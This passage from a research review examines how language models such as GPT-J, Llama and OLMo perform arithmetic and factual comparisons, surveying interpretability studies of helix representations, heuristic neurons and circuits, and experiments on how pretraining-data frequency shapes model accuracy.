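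They describe four steps in GPT-J:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at the operand's own position in the text.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports this division of labour. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of patching all the heads, and 11 of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the effect of patching all the MLPs. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly resembled a helix for the sum, and affected the answer mainly through later components. The later MLPs affected it more directly. GPT-J could still complete 80% of the sums with 99% of its MLP neurons fixed at their average values.

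The crucial calculation in step 3 remains unexplained. GPT-J might use the trigonometric identity

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

which would give the position of the sum from the positions of the operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation. They showed that certain MLPs take in helices for a and b and put out a helix for a + b, but not how they do it.

If this account is right, GPT-J uses the same procedure for 23 and 24. Its errors seem to arise mainly in step 4, when it turns the sum into an answer. GPT-J answered 19.5% of the sums incorrectly, and when its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. The scores for possible answers rose and fell with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also scored highly. The errors don't seem to come from failing to carry a 1, because answers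 that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

The scores also generally declined as the answers got larger. This explains why answers were more often too low than too high, and why GPT-J made more mistakes on sums with large operands. Small numbers are common in text, so the decline could be another case of likely text competing with the correct answer, as McCoy and colleagues found in other tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not test whether corpus frequency caused the decline.

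### Neurons that follow partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They mostly studied Meta's Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 70B.

They first patched one component at a time on a problem such as 226 − 68, using its output from an unrelated problem. If r is the answer to the original problem, r′ the answer to the other, and P and P* their probabilities before and after the swap, the component's effect is

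E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

A component scores highly if swapping its output makes r′ more likely or r less likely. The circuit consisted of the MLPs and a few attention heads. In Llama 3 8B, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication required 20.

To measure how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explained, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

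faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(full model) − S(nothing))

Here S is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. The result averaged 0.96 across the four operations, but this isn't the share of problems the circuit answered correctly. If the correct answer scores slightly below another number, the model gives the wrong answer even though S is close to 1.

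Probes could recover the answer only from layer 16 onwards, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristics there. They patched individual neurons and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5% of the total. For each of these neurons, they recorded which operands activated it and which answers it promoted, and compared both with a list of possible rules. They classified a neuron as following a rule if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most were ones the rule covered. By this measure, 91% of the neurons followed at least one of these rules:

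- Range: an operand or the answer lies between two values. One neuron promoted answers between 150 and 180 in subtraction, which includes 226 − 68 = 158.
- Remainder: an operand or the answer has a particular remainder, such as being even.
- Digit pattern: an operand or the answer has particular digits in particular places.
- Identical operands: both operands are the same, which in subtraction means that the answer is 0.
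- Several answers: the neuron promotes a few unrelated results. This occurred only in division.

Each rule slightly raises the scores of many numbers, and the model answers correctly when enough rules together raise the correct answer's score above the others. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem. Disabling the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply had a far smaller effect.

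These results don't show that the categories are the right description. Nikankin and colleagues devised them after looking at the neurons and acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a model. There are many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so a neuron that does something else could still match one of them.

A bag of heuristics could produce a frequency effect, but the effect need not depend on how often each individual number appears. A neuron that responds to odd operands is trained on examples containing any odd number, common or rare. Frequency would matter more for rules that cover few numbers, or for ranges that people seldom use.

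Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 8B fails when too few heuristics apply, by comparing 50 problems it answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. The failed problems had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer. This suggests that the model may have heuristics for rare numbers that activate unreliably or give the right answer too little support. But the comparison was small and did not take number frequency into account.

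The heuristics developed gradually in Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000, and found more and more of the final heuristic neurons over this period. At each checkpoint, neurons that were also in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. Biderman and colleagues found that the frequency gap in Pythia models of other sizes grew over much of the same period. The two may be related, but nobody has measured both in the same model.

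### How far the two accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that uses the period-5 circle would respond to, for example, operands ending in 2 or 7, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a remainder rule. A neuron that uses the period-100 circle could look like it follows a range rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these periodic features, but consider them part of a more complex mechanism.

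It is unclear whether the neurons jointly build a representation of the sum that later layers use, or whether each independently supports certain answers. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J's middle layers is evidence of a joint representation. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues can't rule this out, because disabling the neurons most relevant to a problem would damage either mechanism. But many partial rules could also produce a joint representation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark can't exclude this until someone explains how GPT-J builds it.

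The two studies also used different problems and prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums with operands up to 99, while Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and the model answered 80.5% of the sums correctly in the first study but only 23% in the second. GPT-J could have a fairly general procedure for small numbers and rely on weaker rules for larger ones.

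The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses modified methods. They also say the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods that a model combines.

More recent work strengthens the case that Llama uses a general procedure for addition. *A geometric calculator inside a neural network*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also reports that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts. A mechanism that handles both months and ordinary numbers is hard to explain as a set of memorised sums.

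Researchers also still use the heuristic account. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) is about whether the same neurons work when a problem appears in symbols, words or code. None of this work has settled how much of a model's arithmetic depends on each mechanism.

All these findings come from models that can represent a number such as 23 as one token. A model that splits numbers into digits has no single embedding for 23, so it would need extra steps to combine the digits, and the frequency of 23 would affect it differently.

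### Circuits and frequency effects in GPT-J

GPT-J is the model with both a measured frequency gap and several studies of its internal workings. The main tests differ enough to make comparison difficult:

| Study | Task | Operands | Solved examples | GPT-J's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues | Multiplication | 0–99 and 1–50 | 2 | 35.9 |
| Razeghi and colleagues | Addition | 0–99 and 1–50 | 2 | 88.2 |
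| Nikankin and colleagues | Multiplication | 0–300 | 0 | 46 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Addition | 0–300 | 0 | 23 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Addition | 0–99 | 0 | 80.5 |

The two sets of evidence overlap most for addition of small numbers. GPT-J was 16.8 points more accurate on the most common tenth of operands than on the least common tenth, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of a general procedure for much the same sums. If they are right, GPT-J has a general procedure for addition but is still more accurate on common operands. BERT seems to show the same combination for verb agreement.

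Part of that gap may come from GPT-J's bias toward small answers rather than from the frequency of individual numbers. The bias makes the model less accurate on sums with large operands, which also tend to be less common.

Multiplication has a larger frequency gap than addition, but the evidence about its mechanism is much weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only multiplication by 1.5, and the helix explained it less fully than it explained addition. Inserting the helix raised the score of the correct answer by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations. Nikankin and colleagues included multiplication but excluded answers above 520, which the model splits into several tokens. Only about a third of the multiplication problems in the frequency study have answers that small. Roughly a third of the problems within the limit are easy ones that multiply by 0 or 1.

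GPT-J's answer of 462 for 23 × 18 doesn't fit the usual pattern of addition errors either, because it is 48 too high and has the wrong last digit.

Both circuit studies also ran their patching experiments only on problems the model answered correctly. This reduces noise but removes many of the problems that create a frequency gap. In multiplication, where GPT-J was 77.6 points more accurate on common numbers, a set of correct answers would contain far more common operands than rare ones. A circuit found from that set would mostly describe how the model succeeds on common numbers, and might not describe what happens when it fails on rare ones.

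Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark report circuit results separately for frequent and rare operands, and nobody else appears to have done so for GPT-J. It is still unknown whether GPT-J uses the same components for 23 as for 24, and whether it uses them equally well.

### Removing weights associated with memorisation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for stored answers another way in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed the parts of OLMo 2 7B that the model uses to recite memorised text, then tested its arithmetic.

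They identified those parts by loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a particular direction. A direction that the model uses for one memorised passage has high curvature on that passage but almost none on other text, so its average over many texts is low. Directions that the model uses for most text have a higher average.

For each weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from two tables. One records how the matrix's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the error gradients at its outputs. If vⱼ is a principal direction of the first table with strength μⱼ, and uᵢ a principal direction of the second with strength λᵢ, they approximate the curvature of the combined direction as

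curvature(i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

In the MLPs of three late layers, they kept the directions with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. The edited model recited only 3.4% of a set of passages from its training text that the original had recited almost perfectly. The table shows how much of its original accuracy it kept on different kinds of task:

| Task | Original accuracy kept (%) |
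|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The mathematics tasks included two-digit addition and subtraction. The edit seemed to damage calculation more than reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On difficult exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

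Merullo and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2 may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or that it may calculate with specialised directions that it seldom uses for anything else. Memorisation is plausible because OLMo 2's developers included plain sums in its mid-training text. But the edit removes directions that few texts use, whether they hold stored answers or part of an adding procedure, so it can't show which explanation is right. The researchers acknowledge that the model may also have a delicate structure for arithmetic like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

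The sheep problem fits that possibility, since 220 is wrong but has the right last digit. Zhou and colleagues produced similar errors by removing the waves that represent approximate size. One mistake is weak evidence, but classifying all the edited model's errors by whether the last digit is right would help distinguish a damaged procedure from missing answers.

Merullo and colleagues did find a link with frequency for facts. After the edit, accuracy changed by only a few points on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies. They ranked the kinds of fact by a measure that only roughly follows frequency and came from an earlier OLMo model.

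They did not make the same comparison for numbers. If OLMo 2 stores separate answers to sums, the edit should damage rare sums more than common ones, just as it damaged rare facts more than common ones. If the model uses one specialised procedure for all sums, the edit should damage common and rare sums of equal difficulty by about the same amount.

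## How frequency acts during training

Corpus counts for a finished model can't show that frequency caused anything, because there is no second model that differs only in those counts. Nobody knows how well GPT-J would have multiplied by 23 if the Pile had contained 23 as often as 24. Frequency is also confounded with other properties. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and people write more about large countries partly because they are large.

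The best way to test whether frequency causes an ability is to change the training text and train again, as Wei and colleagues did with verbs and Briakou and colleagues did with translations. Researchers can also follow one model through its checkpoints to find out what came first, but this is weaker evidence of a cause because nearly all counts rise together during training. By the time a model has processed the number 23 a million times, it has also processed many sums, dates and prices.

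### Estimating a cause without retraining

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) cites the arithmetic results of Razeghi and colleagues as an example of a correlation that doesn't establish a cause. Elazar and colleagues considered retraining large models impractical, so they used existing models to estimate what retraining would show.

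Their test questions were sentences with a gap, such as "Barack Obama was born in ...". A model might fill the gap with Chicago because Obama's name occurs with Chicago more than with any other city, whatever the sentence says about him. To measure this habit, the researchers had to separate it from other variables, Z, that affect both the data and the answer. If X is whether a word is the subject's most frequent companion and Y is whether the model answers with it, the adjusted probability is

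P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

The "do" means that someone sets X instead of observing it. Suppose Z is whether a pair of words often occurs together, and half of all pairs do. A model answers with the top companion in 60% of the frequent pairs and 20% of the rare ones, and with the runner-up in 40% and 10%. Weighting frequent and rare pairs equally gives 40% for the top companion and 25% for the runner-up, so the effect is 15 points. If 90% of top companions but 10% of runners-up belonged to frequent pairs, a raw comparison would give 56% and 13%, a misleading gap of 43 points.

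Elazar and colleagues applied this to 32 BERT-type models. In the standard BERT, a word was 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer if it was the word that appeared most often with the subject. The increase was 12.4 points for the word that appeared most often with the sentence pattern, and 3.0 points for a word that had appeared in that exact sentence. Co-occurrence with the subject had almost no effect in models with random weights, as expected if the effect comes from training. In a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained themselves, the pattern mattered more than the subject (16.6 points against 5.8). The effects of the subject and the pattern settled after about 20 passes through the text, while the effect of exact sentences stayed near zero for the first 30 and then rose slowly.

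The estimates depend on the untestable assumption that the researchers measured every variable that affects both the data and the answer. The researchers also grouped pair counts into broad bins. Paris occurs with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times, yet both pairs fall in the same bin, so the adjustment does not fully separate the effect of being the most frequent companion from the effect of having a higher count.

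### Training small models to compare countries

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports a more direct test, in which the researchers changed the training text. The main task was to choose between two countries, such as France, which is mentioned about 212 million times in OLMo 2's training corpus, and Brazil, which is larger but mentioned about 67 million times.

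The researchers trained models with 163 million weights from scratch, using GPT-2's design. They trained each model for two passes over about a billion tokens of text from OLMo 2's corpus. Models this small did not learn the task from natural text alone, so the researchers mixed in synthetic sentences that gave correct answers in the same wording as the test. These sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the tokens.

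At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, the three non-zero amounts come to about 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 sentences per pass. There are 23,220 possible pairs of countries, so the smallest amount could not have covered most pairs.

Every 200 steps, the researchers saved a checkpoint and asked it about each pair in both orders. They then used a logistic regression to predict the model's choices, right or wrong:

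log odds of choosing the first country = b + w₁ log(mentions of first / mentions of second) + w₂ log(area of first / area of second)

The mention counts cover only the text the model had processed by that step. The constant b measures a preference for whichever country is in first or second place. It can't reflect a preference for a particular country, because each country appears equally often in both places.

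A strategy's score is how much accuracy the regression loses when that strategy's term is removed. If the full regression predicts 85% of the choices and the version without the mentions term predicts 75%, frequency scores 10 points. The strategy with the highest score defines the model's phase. Because larger countries tend to have more mentions, the regression can partly replace the size term with the mentions term, or the reverse, so the scores may understate both strategies.

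### Frequency, position and correct comparison

All the models began by favouring the country they had encountered more often. What happened next depended on the amount of synthetic text:

| Synthetic sentences (% of tokens) | Frequency | Position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.01 | Same | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
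| 0.1 | Same | Brief | Appears around step 2,500 |
| 1 | Same | Never appears | Appears within 1,000 steps |

In the position phase, a model mostly chooses the country named first in the question, or mostly the one named second. The researchers suggest that models learn the easiest useful pattern first. Frequency can be learned from single words, position depends on sentence structure, and a correct comparison requires facts about both countries.

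Step 200 was the first checkpoint, so the frequency phase may have peaked even earlier. The phase was almost identical with and without synthetic sentences, so those sentences did not cause it.

The third phase seems to require a minimum amount of relevant text, between 0.01% and 0.1%. The researchers describe this as a threshold below which learning the task doesn't reduce the prediction error enough to displace the shortcuts. The four amounts tested are too few to show whether the change is sudden. Training also stopped at step 7,560, so a model trained on less synthetic text might have learned the task with more training.

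In the experiment with withheld pairs, the researchers trained a model with 1% synthetic text and left out all sentences about 4,644 of the pairs. By the end of training, the true areas predicted the model's choices on those pairs about as well as its choices on the others. This rules out a simple lookup table of pairs as the explanation, at least with that much synthetic text.

The model may not be comparing the two countries' areas. In the synthetic sentences, Russia is the answer whenever it appears, and Luxembourg hardly ever is. A model could learn how often each country is the answer when it appears and choose the one with the higher rate, which would work on new pairs without any knowledge of area. The regression can't distinguish these methods because it describes only the model's answers. The researchers did not look for circuits, so they leave open whether the position bias comes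 from attention heads that copy earlier text, and whether the model internally represents how common a country is.

### Making every country equally common

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the synthetic text at 0.1% and changed how often it and the natural text mentioned each country. The most common country had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest when both kinds of text had a Zipfian distribution, as natural text normally does, and 11 times as many when both were as close to uniform as the researchers could make them.

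For questions about area and gross domestic product, the frequency phase was strong whenever the natural text was Zipfian. It became much weaker when the natural text was uniform, and nearly disappeared when the synthetic text was uniform too. Correct comparison appeared earliest and scored highest when both texts were uniform, and was weakest when both were Zipfian.

The weaker frequency phase partly results from the design. If all countries are about equally common, there is little difference in frequency for a model to follow or for the regression to detect. The effect on correct comparison is more informative because it shows that the distribution of mentions influences how soon a model learns a task. The shortcut may delay learning when it works well, or models may just need more examples of rare countries, since the test weights every country equally and the rarest had only 26 mentions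 in the Zipfian natural text.

The result was different for questions about which of two people was born later, where the frequency phase was strong when the synthetic sentences were Zipfian and weaker when they were uniform. The researchers suggest that synthetic sentences matter more here because natural text mentions these people much less often than it mentions countries. The most mentioned person had only 9,598 mentions, compared with 165,998 for the most mentioned country.

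The bias towards common countries that remained at late checkpoints could partly reflect how hard the questions were. It is easy to compare the areas of a large, often-mentioned country and a small, obscure one. When the larger country is the less common one, the two probably tend to be closer in area, which makes the question harder.

The frequency score falls during training, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that the accuracy gap in arithmetic grew. The form of the questions may explain the difference. When a model must choose between two countries, it can pick the more frequent one even if it has not learned the answer. But it has almost no chance of guessing a product correctly, so the accuracy gap in multiplication starts near zero.

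### OLMo 2 from 1 billion to 32 billion weights

To find out whether larger models go through the same phases, the researchers applied the regression to 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo 2 models, without adding any synthetic sentences. The table gives their results for country area:

| Model | Accuracy at first checkpoint (%) | Accuracy at last checkpoint (%) | Correct comparison appears |
|---|---|---|---|
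| 1B | 59.8 | 60.9 | Never |
| 7B | 65.1 | 64.7 | Never |
| 13B | 66.7 | 74.4 | At about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 56.4 | 84.5 | At about 400 billion tokens |

In all four models, frequency was briefly important at the start of training, and then position became important. The two smaller models stayed in the position phase. The 7B model was about as accurate at the first checkpoint as at the last, so its accuracy does not show that its strategy had changed. The test presents each pair in both orders, so a model that relied only on position would score exactly 50%. Even the smaller models must therefore have used some other information.

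The researchers tested the 32B model on nine comparisons, including film release years and university endowments. Each comparison had two variants, one asking for the larger value and one for the smaller. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of the 18 variants.

These included eight of the nine comparisons where the correct answer was the smaller value, for which the more common name is usually wrong. This suggests that the model was choosing the more familiar name instead of using partial knowledge of the task. Some comparisons skipped a phase, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order.

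By the first public checkpoint, a model has processed billions of tokens, so the researchers reran the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training. Frequency was the best predictor in seven of the nine comparisons from step 200 onwards. In the other two, the true values were the best predictor, which the researchers attribute to noise because the model was poor at those comparisons even at the end of training.

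The larger models show the same sequence but not its cause, because nobody retrained a 32B model on text that mentions every country equally often. The evidence that the distribution of mentions changes the phases comes only from models with 163 million weights.

### Frequency thresholds for linear representations

Entity comparisons have two possible answers, but a question such as which instrument Miles Davis played has many. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examines how models get from a subject to such an answer, and whether how they do this depends on how often the two occur together in the pretraining data.

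Let s be the model's representation of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final representation from which it produces "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between them. For some kinds of fact, however, one linear formula approximates the whole computation:

o ≈ Ws + b

The same matrix W and constant b serve for every musician. The researchers calculated W from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s changed o, and averaging the results. They evaluated each formula in two ways:

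- Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same answer as the model.
- Causality is how often the formula can be used to change the model's answer. The researchers run the formula in reverse to work out what change in s should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", then make that change and check the answer.

They mainly relied on causality, because an early checkpoint that gives the same answer to every question can score highly on faithfulness.

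One study measured 24 kinds of fact in GPT-J and two OLMo models, and followed the OLMo models through eight checkpoints. The average number of times subject and answer occurred together correlated strongly with causality (r = 0.82). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59).

Causality was usually above 90% once the subjects and answers of a kind of fact had appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training this happened. Because these are averages across many facts, they don't mean that a model learns each fact after 1,000 examples. Three models are too few to establish that larger models need fewer examples.

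A model can answer accurately without a good linear formula. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five solved examples, but the linear formula's causality score was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together 21 times in the corpus. The model may therefore use a different method for these rare facts, perhaps one closer to looking up each fact separately. A poor linear fit doesn't show what that method is, though, because it only rules out one simple description.

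The researchers also reversed the analysis, using measurements of the language model to predict corpus counts. They trained a statistical predictor on some kinds of fact and tested it on others. When its inputs included faithfulness and causality, its estimate of how often an answer such as "The Beatles" occurs in the corpus was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Its success rate was about 30 percentage points lower when it used only the language model's accuracy and answer probabilities.

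A predictor trained on OLMo-7B also worked on GPT-J, where its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value 65% of the time, compared with 42% without the linear measures. A predictor trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B scored 49% with those measures and 41% without them. Estimates of how often a subject and answer occur together were barely better than guessing the average.

Individual estimates could be far off. For "Princess Diana", which occurs 27,094 times, the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The method might give a rough idea of what a secret corpus contains, but it is too imprecise to replace a count in a study of individual numbers.

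The researchers make no causal claim, because testing one would require expensive retraining. Facts about countries, for instance, may be both common and unusually regular, so frequency may not be what makes their representations linear.

### Rewriting part of a corpus

Retraining from a late checkpoint is cheaper than starting again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a procedure for it:

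1. Choose test questions on which a checkpoint shows the behaviour of interest, such as facts it has just learned.
2. In the text that the model processed since the previous checkpoint, find the documents that might have caused the behaviour.
3. Rewrite those documents, go back to the previous checkpoint, and repeat that part of training with the new text.

The causal effect is the difference between the original checkpoint and the retrained one. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't have to fall to zero for a cause to be real, because there can be other causes. They applied the procedure to facts, gender bias and multiple-choice questions. Their results support the link between co-occurrence and model behaviour, but the documents they identified did not fully explain what the models could do.

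One difficulty is finding the documents that support a given fact. Many texts contain both "Paris" and "France" without mentioning a capital, while others may support the same fact in different words. The procedure also leaves the earlier training unchanged, so it measures what one portion of text adds to a model that has already learned a good deal.

Changing the training text can also alter more than the researcher intends, as the random words that Chen and colleagues inserted may have done. The researchers who studied entity comparison had to choose different documents to make countries appear equally often, which might mean fewer documents about American politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar. They acknowledge that these changes in subject could have affected their results.

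The opposite problem is that a deletion may leave the relevant information in place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied why models represent the months as points on a circle. Their theory concerns word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. For months i and j, such a model learns approximately

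M(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

where P(i, j) is how often the two occur together and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs at all. Karkada and colleagues found that this depends mostly on the time between the months, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. A table with this property looks the same whichever month comes first. Its main patterns are waves, and the strongest is a sine and cosine pair that completes one cycle per year. Together, the two give each month a position on a circle. Large language models have a similar circle.

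The formula divides by the frequency of each month, so in this theory a common month has no advantage over a rare one. A real model might still place a rare word less accurately, because it has fewer examples to estimate the pattern from.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size. They explain that many other words also vary with the time of year. For example, if January occurs near "snow" and July near "beach", those words still indicate where each month belongs. Similarly, deleting all the text in which 23 occurs near 414 could leave plenty of evidence about both numbers. Even if the deletion had no effect on multiplication, that text might still have mattered in the original training.

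### A digit missing from the sums

The extreme case of rarity is a number that a model has never had to add. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained models of GPT-2's size on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every sum with zero in the question or as the whole answer. Each digit was a separate token, so the models still had to write a zero at the end of answers such as 10. These zeros made up 2.5% of the tokens the models learned to produce, so the models knew the symbol without having seen it used as a quantity.

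None of the models learned to handle zero, even after 50,000 training steps. Some had first trained on ordinary English text with mathematical symbols removed and most numbers converted to words, but this didn't help by itself. Two larger models, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed when they had to learn arithmetic with new symbols for the digits.

With only 64 sums containing zero among the 10,000, the model with English training answered more than 60% of the zero problems correctly, and with 1,024 it answered more than 90%. English training reduced the number of examples needed for the same accuracy by about half (an estimated 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.2% to 55.9%). Accuracy rose over a range of example counts, so these results don't identify a single threshold at which a model learns to handle zero.

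Zeng and colleagues repeated the first experiment with each of the other digits. Models performed best without a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4, 5 or 6, and worst without 0 or 9. When the researchers used base 8, where 7 is the highest digit, 0 and 7 were the hardest to do without. Part of zero's difficulty therefore seems to come from being at the end of the range, where a digit has neighbours on only one side. The embeddings of middle digits also closely resembled those of more of the other digits, which fits this explanation.

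The model's errors are the most useful evidence of how it adds. When the missing digit was 5, 80% of the wrong answers to questions containing a 5 would have been correct if the 5 had been a 6, and another 9% if it had been a 4. When the missing digit was 7, 89% of the errors would have been correct if the 7 had been a 6. The model seems to have added correctly but confused the unfamiliar digit with a neighbouring one. One would expect such consistent substitutions from a general procedure with a poor representation of one input, but not from a store of memorised sums.

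These percentages come from a single training run. Zero also behaved differently. When a question contained a zero, the model's wrong answers mostly fitted a 4 or a 5 in its place, rather than its neighbour, 1. The model may have learned so little about zero that it treated zero as a typical digit.

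## Using corpus counts to test a claimed circuit

Researchers can use corpus counts to test a claimed circuit. If certain components of GPT-J carry out addition, they should do so for rare numbers as well as common ones, and the counts show which numbers are rare.

The test below is a proposal. Nobody appears to have run all of it on an arithmetic circuit, although one study did much of it for a simpler task. It has six steps:

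1. State which inputs the claim covers.
2. Count the terms, task variants and answers in the training corpus.
3. Write down how accuracy should vary with those counts if the claim is right.
4. Sample test items evenly across the range of frequencies.
5. Ablate the circuit separately on common and rare items.
6. Repeat the test at several checkpoints.

### From a claim to a prediction

A circuit may not work far beyond the prompts researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives examples from GPT-2, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. One circuit, found on prompts with added filler, had a faithfulness score of 0.18 on those prompts, 0.33 on plain prompts about two people, and −0.18 on prompts about three people. A claim about "addition" therefore needs to specify which sums it covers, such as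 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, written in digits.

The counts should cover all the text the model processed, including any mid-training data. For addition, researchers need to know how often each number, each answer, and sums in the tested format occur. To test for lookup, they also need to know how often the two numbers being added occur near their sum.

They can then write the prediction as a regression, adding 1 to every count so that missing items have a logarithm:

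log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ log(count of the rarer number) + b₂ log(count of both numbers near the answer) + b₃ log(count of the answer) + b₄ (number of carries)

If the model represents rare numbers poorly, b₁ should be positive. If it looks up stored answers, b₂ should be positive, and if it favours likely text, b₃ should be positive. If it uses a procedure that works equally well on all numbers, all three should be close to zero. Researchers should commit to a prediction before the test, because almost any mechanism can be made to fit the scores afterwards. The counts also tend to rise together, so the test needs problems on which they differ, such as adding two common numbers that seldom appear near their sum.

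Sampling evenly across frequency groups matters because a random sample would contain few rare problems. Suppose a test has 900 common problems and 100 rare ones, and a circuit reproduces the model's answers on 98% of the common problems but only 30% of the rare ones. Its overall score is 91%, which hides the failure on rare problems. Group size matters too, because with 200 problems per group and accuracy near 80%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 8 points between groups.

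### One circuit for common and rare words

If ablating the circuit ruins accuracy on both common and rare items, both depend on it. The difference in accuracy between them must then come from how well the circuit handles rare items, or from what happens before or after it. If only the common items fail, the model handles the rare ones in some other way. If only the rare items fail, the model may have another way to produce the common answers, such as recalling memorized ones. Researchers should compare each drop with the starting accuracy, because accuracy that is already low can't fall far.

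*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a comparison for its copying task, in which a model continues a repeated sequence of words from one frequency band. The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on four bands of lower-case words, matched for word length. A fifth set mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency.

An automatic method found the circuits by removing one connection at a time and keeping those whose removal changed the output by more than a set amount. Running it three times for each set of words in each model produced 75 circuits.

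At first, the model seemed to treat rare words differently. In the 1.4B model, the circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words.

Further tests suggested that the models used the same computation for all five sets of words. The researchers started with the connections common to all five sets and added those found for only one set. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that set and by 73.3 points on the others. They also inserted activations from a run on one set into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

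The exact connections in a circuit were partly arbitrary. In the 1.4B model, two circuits from the same band had an overlap of 0.385 (connections in both, divided by connections in either), compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. The tests found a difference in these models.

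This is good evidence that one mechanism copies both common and rare words, but the four larger models had almost no frequency effect to explain. They copied at least 92.9% of the words correctly in every band. Only the 70M model was significantly less accurate on rare words, with 30.1% in the rarest band and 67.0% in the most common. Connections found for one band also helped the other bands least in that model. The researchers suggest that the method may simply have found noisier circuits there. GPT-J has a much larger accuracy gap in multiplication, so the result may not apply to it.

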